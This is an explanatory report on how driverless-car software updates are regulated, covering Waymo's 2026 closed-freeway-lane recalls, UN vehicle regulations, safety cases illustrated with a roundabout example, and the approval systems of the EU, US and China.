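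Sharing software also lets the operator find a fault sooner and correct it everywhere. One car driving 150 miles a day would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles fault about every 18 years, while a fleet of 4,488 such cars would encounter it every day and a half. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. That same day, Waymo changed how its fleet operated. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

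During a gradual release, cars running the old version also encounter cars running the new one. If 10% of the cars have the new version, 18% of random encounters between two cars from the fleet are between different versions. Regression tests in which every car runs the same version don't cover these encounters. A policy trained among copies of itself may learn to enter a roundabout when a car already in it would have to brake, and a car running the old version might not brake.

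Cars running different versions of a safety filter can also exceed their shared safety budget. In one example of Xu and colleagues' method, the rear car may use 81% of a pair's budget and the front car 19%. If the front car still ran an older version that splits the budget evenly, it could use 50%, and the total could reach 131%. The operator would have to prove that the mix of versions is safe or update all the cars at once.

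### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, before and after a software update meant to stop them.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned works in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
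| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates all its driverless cars. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls. |

Waymo's filing describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn counts from the new recall documents, which report no collisions or injuries in these events.

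California could act quickly because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted mainly because cars kept entering active work zones where people were present, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The freeway ban applies to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It stays in force until Waymo shows that its correction works. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's wider pause affected five of its 13 operating areas.

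In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and a software remedy does not have to involve a workshop visit. Both November recalls appear to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. As of 30 November, the closed-lane recall still had no permanent fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The second recall concerns police officers and others directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that occurred after a Waymo followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, 13 days before filing the recall.

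None of this shows that learning caused the faults. According to the 26E035 filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the works, or both. The filing does not mention learning, and hand-written rules can also rank hazards wrongly. The problem may have returned in October because the June update missed some kinds of closure, or because a later release undid part of that update.

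There are similar doubts about an earlier fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began checking this remedy on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had fully deployed it.

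Those incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have helped. Suppose a fleet had five incidents in a million miles before an update and ten in eight million miles after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate fell by 75%. ITF therefore recommends that operators report distances and driving conditions along with incidents.

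### What the UN rules require

NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and UN Regulation No. 156 governs later changes to its software.

Glama's copy of the regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. A retrained policy counts as an update because retraining changes the network's parameters. Manufacturers need documented processes, called a software update management system, for identifying each version, selecting suitable vehicles and assessing whether an update affects safety or an approved feature. If an update affects an approved feature, the manufacturer may have to get the authority to extend the approval before release.

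The regulation also requires that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails during installation. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against a bad driving policy that installs correctly.

According to a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. The document describes how the current system works and does not itself legally ban training in the field. But a car that kept changing its own policy would have no fixed version to assess, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could fit it into these rules.

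### Auditing the developer instead of each update

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the UN's working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. It would supplement the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Regulators would check these processes instead of setting technical requirements for the AI, and the company would not need a new approval for each model update.

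The main argument for checking a company's processes instead of re-approving each change is speed. If a fix would prevent two crashes a month and re-approval takes three months, six avoidable crashes happen during the wait. Lengthy approval also encourages companies to save up changes for one large release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a new fault. Checking processes also directly addresses some known weaknesses. In April 2026 the United Kingdom asked the UN group to add poor change management and a lack of independence between developers and testers to its list of risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

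The main argument against it is that a company can follow a good process and still release a bad update. After the spring incidents, Waymo's field safety committee reviewed them and restricted freeway driving, its safety board decided on a recall, and the company updated every driverless car. An auditor might have approved each step, yet there were 11 more closed-lane incidents in the autumn. The certification company TÜV, which has a commercial interest in more frequent checks, points out that any software change can affect safety.

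Auditors may also struggle to judge the processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the countries that proposed the UN group noted that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, and the Dutch proposal is only one contribution to its work.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting a company release small policy updates under an audited process, but requiring a new approval when an update adds a type of road or changes the filter, the perception software or anything else that a safety proof depends on. For the small updates, the regulator could run its own regression tests on scenarios the company has never seen. These tests would take computing time rather than months, and would check the new version itself as well as its paperwork.

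## Safety cases and approval rules

An authority that audits a company or approves a vehicle has to weigh proofs, track tests, simulations and crash records together. A safety case organises this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims that people can check separately.

### A safety case for one roundabout

Suppose an operator wants to run ten radio-linked cars on a roundabout at up to 30 km/h. A learned policy drives each car, and Xu and colleagues' filter adjusts the policy's commands so that the car can always come to a full stop. The operator's top-level claim is that the cars will not hit one another or anyone else on this roundabout. The table divides this claim into six smaller ones.

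| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | If its assumptions hold, the filter prevents every collision | The proof, and a comparison of the software's output with an independent calculation | The software departs from the proof |
| Vehicle model | Every car can brake at 4.5 m/s² or more | 60 emergency stops on wet asphalt, none weaker than 6 m/s² | Ice or worn tyres |
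| Sensing | Each car has its neighbours' positions to within 20 cm | 10,000 positions checked with surveying equipment | Larger errors where trees block satellite signals |
| Other road users | Everyone on the roundabout runs the filter | A week of video | One cyclist |
| Software faults | If any computer fails, the cars stop safely | 1,000 tests in which engineers disable a component | One fault that disables the filter and the emergency brake together |
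| Monitoring | The operator learns of a broken assumption before it causes harm | Alarms for weak braking, position errors and intruders, with a test every morning | An alarm that uses the same faulty sensor as the car |

On an ordinary roundabout, the claim about other road users is false. If the video shows 400 cyclists a day, the top claim fails, however good the evidence for the filter and the brakes. The operator could switch to a filter that allows for every lawful move a cyclist might make, but would then have to weaken the top claim to cover only collisions the cars cause. Or it could narrow the operational design domain by gating the approach roads to keep everyone else out.

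With gates, the claim becomes that nobody enters while the cars are moving. Under the 3/n rule for collision-free records, ninety days without an intruder would still be compatible with one intruder a month. The operator therefore adds sensors at the gates, 30 m from the roundabout, that signal every car to brake when someone enters. A person running at 5 m/s needs six seconds to reach the cars. If the signal takes one second to arrive, cars braking at 4.5 m/s² from 30 km/h stop less than three seconds after the person enters. They also don't hit one another, because the filter has already checked that they can all stop together.

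A change to one claim often affects another. Even after sixty good stops, up to 5% of stops could be weaker, so the operator assumes braking of 4.5 m/s² instead of 6, and the stopping distance rises from 5.8 m to 7.7 m. If two cars' positions are each wrong by 20 cm, the gap between them can be 40 cm smaller than the filter calculates, so the operator raises the required clearance from 10 cm to 50 cm. But Xu and colleagues' proof assumes exact positions, so someone also has to extend it to errors that vary from step to step. And a car whose computer freezes may stop sending radio messages, so the other cars have to brake when its messages stop.

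If the operator is 99% sure of each of the first five claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 95%. Monitoring can shorten the time the cars keep driving after one of the other claims becomes false, but it doesn't make those claims true. The safety case covers only ten slow cars behind gates.

### What the engineering standards cover

Several published standards help engineers build such a case. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm, and whether a driver could prevent that harm. A driverless car has no driver to do so, so a fault that disables the brakes in traffic gets the highest rating, ASIL D. For that rating, the standard suggests a target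 of fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours.

A car can also hit someone while every component works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera. ISO 21448 (2022) covers these hazards, along with foreseeable misuse. It calls for engineers to make known dangerous scenarios safe and to search for unknown ones. The cyclist on the roundabout is such a hazard, because the filter works as designed, but its designers assumed that every road user would be a cooperating car.

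ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, including their training and test data. If the gate sensors use a neural network to recognise people, the operator would need evidence that the training images included children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing. The driving policy needs less evidence of this kind about collisions, because the filter checks every action the policy proposes.

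UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists topics the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and requires no particular technology. An assessor could use the lists to find questions the argument leaves unanswered, such as what happens when a gate sensor fails or who replaces worn tyres. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also cites ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for designing and testing automated driving systems.

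None of these standards sets an acceptable crash rate. A company that follows them has looked for faults and hazards systematically, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with the same technical requirements but different legal effects. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, and countries must write it into their own law before it applies. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records twelve votes for the global regulation, including those of China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.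 Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

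*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's account of the draft from early 2026, describes what manufacturers have to provide. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a lawyer's summary of the final text, lists the same main elements.

- **A safety management system.** The company needs processes for controlling risk from development until after the vehicles are on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
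- **A safety case.** Its claims, arguments and evidence have to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, which the manufacturer has to describe.
- **Credible tests.** The evidence combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities judge whether the simulation tools are accurate enough for their purpose, and can demand demonstrations or more tests.
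- **Reports from service.** The manufacturer monitors its vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety data.

At the roundabout, an auditor would look at how the operator decides when to replace tyres, and an assessor would check whether the 60 stops in wet conditions support the assumed braking performance. If an intruder got past the gates after approval, the operator would have to investigate whether the safety case was still valid.

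The draft also has requirements for driving, but Sidley points out that they contain no numbers. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which resembles legal safety. If a collision is unavoidable, the system has to try to make it less severe.

Approval doesn't settle where a car should stop in an emergency. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts who wrote guidance on the new rules removed a passage about the chosen stopping place and postponed deciding what to do when that place contributes to a collision, as a spot just beyond a bend can. Canada has proposed listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of places to stop.

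The experts also disagree about who counts as another road user. In May 2026, Sentient Futures, a group that campaigns for animals, proposed including animals in the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car might encounter. Some experts asked whether a wider definition would make cars respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

### As safe as a competent and careful driver

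Both sets of rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver. In a report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission considered this standard and two others: being as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and being safer than the average driver. Some respondents to its consultation thought all three were too low.

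Manufacturers can apply the standard in different ways, and their choice can change the verdict on the same crash. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions some approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour.

Suppose the reference driver starts to brake one second after a pedestrian steps out, and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, this driver needs 28 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, the reference driver hits them, so an automated car that also hits them at the same speed meets the standard. But if children had been playing on the kerb, a careful driver would have slowed to 30 km/h, needed only about 13 m to stop and missed the pedestrian. A test of behaviour could fail the car for not slowing down, even if nobody stepped out.

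A July revision of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats neither approach as better. Manufacturers may choose either approach or combine them, but should explain how they apply the standard, taking national differences into account. This flexibility suits systems that work in different ways, but two manufacturers could each meet the standard by a measure that the other would fail. The guidance went to the UN forum in November 2026, with a target adoption date of March 2027.

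The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, made a related criticism of draft EU rules. It welcomed a requirement that cars anticipate danger, but objected that the rules included no explicit assessment of whether cars do so. In the example, the careful driver differs from the reference driver by anticipating danger.

### Approval before sale

The EU uses type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority can read the safety case, question the engineers and refuse approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate steps for authorising vehicles and licensing operators, according to Gardner.

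The first authority's judgement is very important because other countries may rely on it under mutual recognition. A car approved in one country may encounter different signs and priority rules in another. ETSC says an audit is not enough to show that the car follows another country's traffic rules, and it wants tests on that country's roads. It also wants tests of whether the car detects that it has crossed the border.

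The British government and its approval agency have raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could go through one audit and sell the same system to several carmakers. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, they are concerned that suppliers could withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. For example, if a filter's supplier assumes braking of 6 m/s² and a carmaker fits tyres that allow only 5 m/s², the filter and the car could each pass their own assessment and still be unsafe together.

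### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can later investigate and seek a recall. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, used its permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

By law, the federal standards must be specific and objective, like a maximum stopping distance that anyone can measure. A duty to show that a system is "free from unreasonable risk" does not easily meet this requirement, because two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

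The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comments on the draft, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though the text may influence American regulators and manufacturers.

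NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs for a year and may last longer, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agency plans to publish draft chapters one at a time before combining them. Possible subjects include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and roadworks. A company could follow this guidance and produce much the same safety case as in Europe, but it could also ignore it and still sell its vehicles.

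NHTSA's work on binding rules has been narrower. In September 2025, it announced plans to amend standards for gear selectors, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights, because they were written for vehicles with human drivers. The changes would make it easier to build cars without steering wheels, but they wouldn't require tests of how well those cars drive. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

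### China's more detailed standard

China led the drafting of the global regulation's core content, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and is using it as the basis for a mandatory national standard. In June 2026, China's industry ministry was speeding up work on the standard, which will cover Level 3 systems, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within their operational design domain. The standard will have more detailed technical requirements than the UN text, and stricter requirements for training and informing users.

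GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in January China's representative described the national rules as the UN draft with additional provisions. The global regulation allows countries to set stricter rules. A manufacturer might therefore use much of the same safety case in China and Europe but still need further tests for China.

### Judgement or a fixed pass mark

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group acknowledged that the new rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The main objection is that the developer, which earns nothing until the authority approves the system, writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence.

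A developer can report every result accurately and still produce a misleading safety case. The roundabout operator, for example, could carry out its 60 stops in August on new tyres. The assessor would have to think to ask about November, when wet leaves cover the road.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and an independent adviser had been involved in it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case missed design flaws it should have revealed, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long was safe.

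Fixed pass marks make this kind of self-deception harder because the authority chooses the test, every manufacturer takes the same one, and the public can compare the results. But a test covers only what its designers thought of, and manufacturers can tune their software to pass it, as ITF warned about fixed sets of scenarios.

Passing a test may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a car handles 300 varied roundabout entries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A car that enters ten roundabouts a day could then fail once every ten days on average. A pass mark based on injuries on public roads would be more meaningful, but a new system has to drive there for a long time before anyone can measure its injury rate.

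Supporters of safety cases reply that the developer does not make the final decision. External auditors examine its processes, the authority can demand more tests, and reports from vehicles in service can expose a bad argument. These checks are real but limited. An audit of the tyre-replacement process doesn't measure the grip of the tyres. Service reports may arrive only after someone has been hurt, and the manufacturer writes them. In the American crash reports that Jang studied, operators sometimes failed to make clear that the automated car had struck the other vehicle.

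The rules also leave gaps for auditors. A British paper from September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that Regulation No. 185 has some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

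The roundabout example suggests dividing the work between fixed tests and reviewed arguments. An authority could set pass marks for braking on a wet road, position errors and how quickly a car stops after a computer fails, since engineers can measure all of these. It could even take the measurements itself. No single number can show that the operator has thought of every kind of person who might enter, so that claim needs an argument and a sceptical assessor to review it. Fixed tests would limit what the developer can assume and give the assessor more time for the claims that depend on judgement.

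### When one network does all the driving

The roundabout case makes separate claims about sensing and driving. This is difficult for an end-to-end system, where a single AI model does both. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own rules.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the Japanese paper, end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce because they rely less on detailed maps. But it is hard to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident.

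Suppose a car hits a cyclist. If the car has separate modules, its records might show that the vision software detected the cyclist 12 m away but the prediction software forecast that they would stop. Engineers would then know which part to correct. With an end-to-end system, they might have only the camera images and the steering and braking commands. They could change the images and rerun the model to see what affected its decision, but this would give less direct evidence of what went wrong.

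The sensing claim has a similar problem. The operator could check 10,000 positions because the cars calculated them. If the model never outputs a position, the operator has nothing to compare with the surveying equipment's measurements and has to test whole drives instead, which takes far more data to rule out rare failures.

A separate safety filter with its own source of position data could restore some of the structure, because the operator could then argue that the filter is safe without explaining how the model works. But the extra sensors and software, and perhaps a map of the lanes, could offset much of the expected saving.

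Japan has not yet proposed specific requirements. It plans to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need special rules, and only then amend the regulations. The UN group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.
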